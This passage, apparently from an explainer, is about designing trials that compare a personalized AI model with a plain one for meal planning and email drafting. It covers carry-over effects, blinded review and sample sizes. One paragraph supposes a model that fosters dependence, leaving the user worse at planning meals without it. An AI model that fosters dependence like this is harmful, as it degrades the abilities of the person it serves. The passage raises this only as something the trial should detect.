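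Carry-over, in which one week affects the next, is harder to deal with. Suppose the fitted model raises her approval from 50% to 70%, partly by teaching her recipes, and half the benefit lasts into the following plain week. Approval that week will be 60%, so the trial will measure a difference of 10 points instead of 20 and undervalue the app. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many evenings.

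The opposite can happen if she comes to depend on the app. If she stops planning meals herself and approval in the plain weeks falls to 40%, the fitted model will appear to raise approval by 30 points. Part of that difference exists only because the model harmed her by making her worse at managing without it.

Ignoring the first few days after each switch would remove the effect of leftovers in the fridge, but not of a new skill or a lost habit. Longer periods with each version mean fewer switches, but also fewer periods to compare. Maya could record a month of dinners before she starts using the app and check whether her later plain weeks are better or worse than that month. This comparison isn't randomized, so a change in her job or the season could also explain a difference, but a large decline would be a reason to suspect dependence.

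Email is easier to test than dinner because a person may write many messages a day, and a draft to the bank probably has little effect on how they judge the next one to a friend. Someone who writes ten messages a day could have the software randomly choose the fitted or the plain model to draft each one, and would reach 334 messages in about five weeks. They could review the messages a week later without knowing which model had drafted each one. This would show whether the fitted model wrote email they were glad to have sent, but it would not measure whether they were happy spending so much of the day on email.
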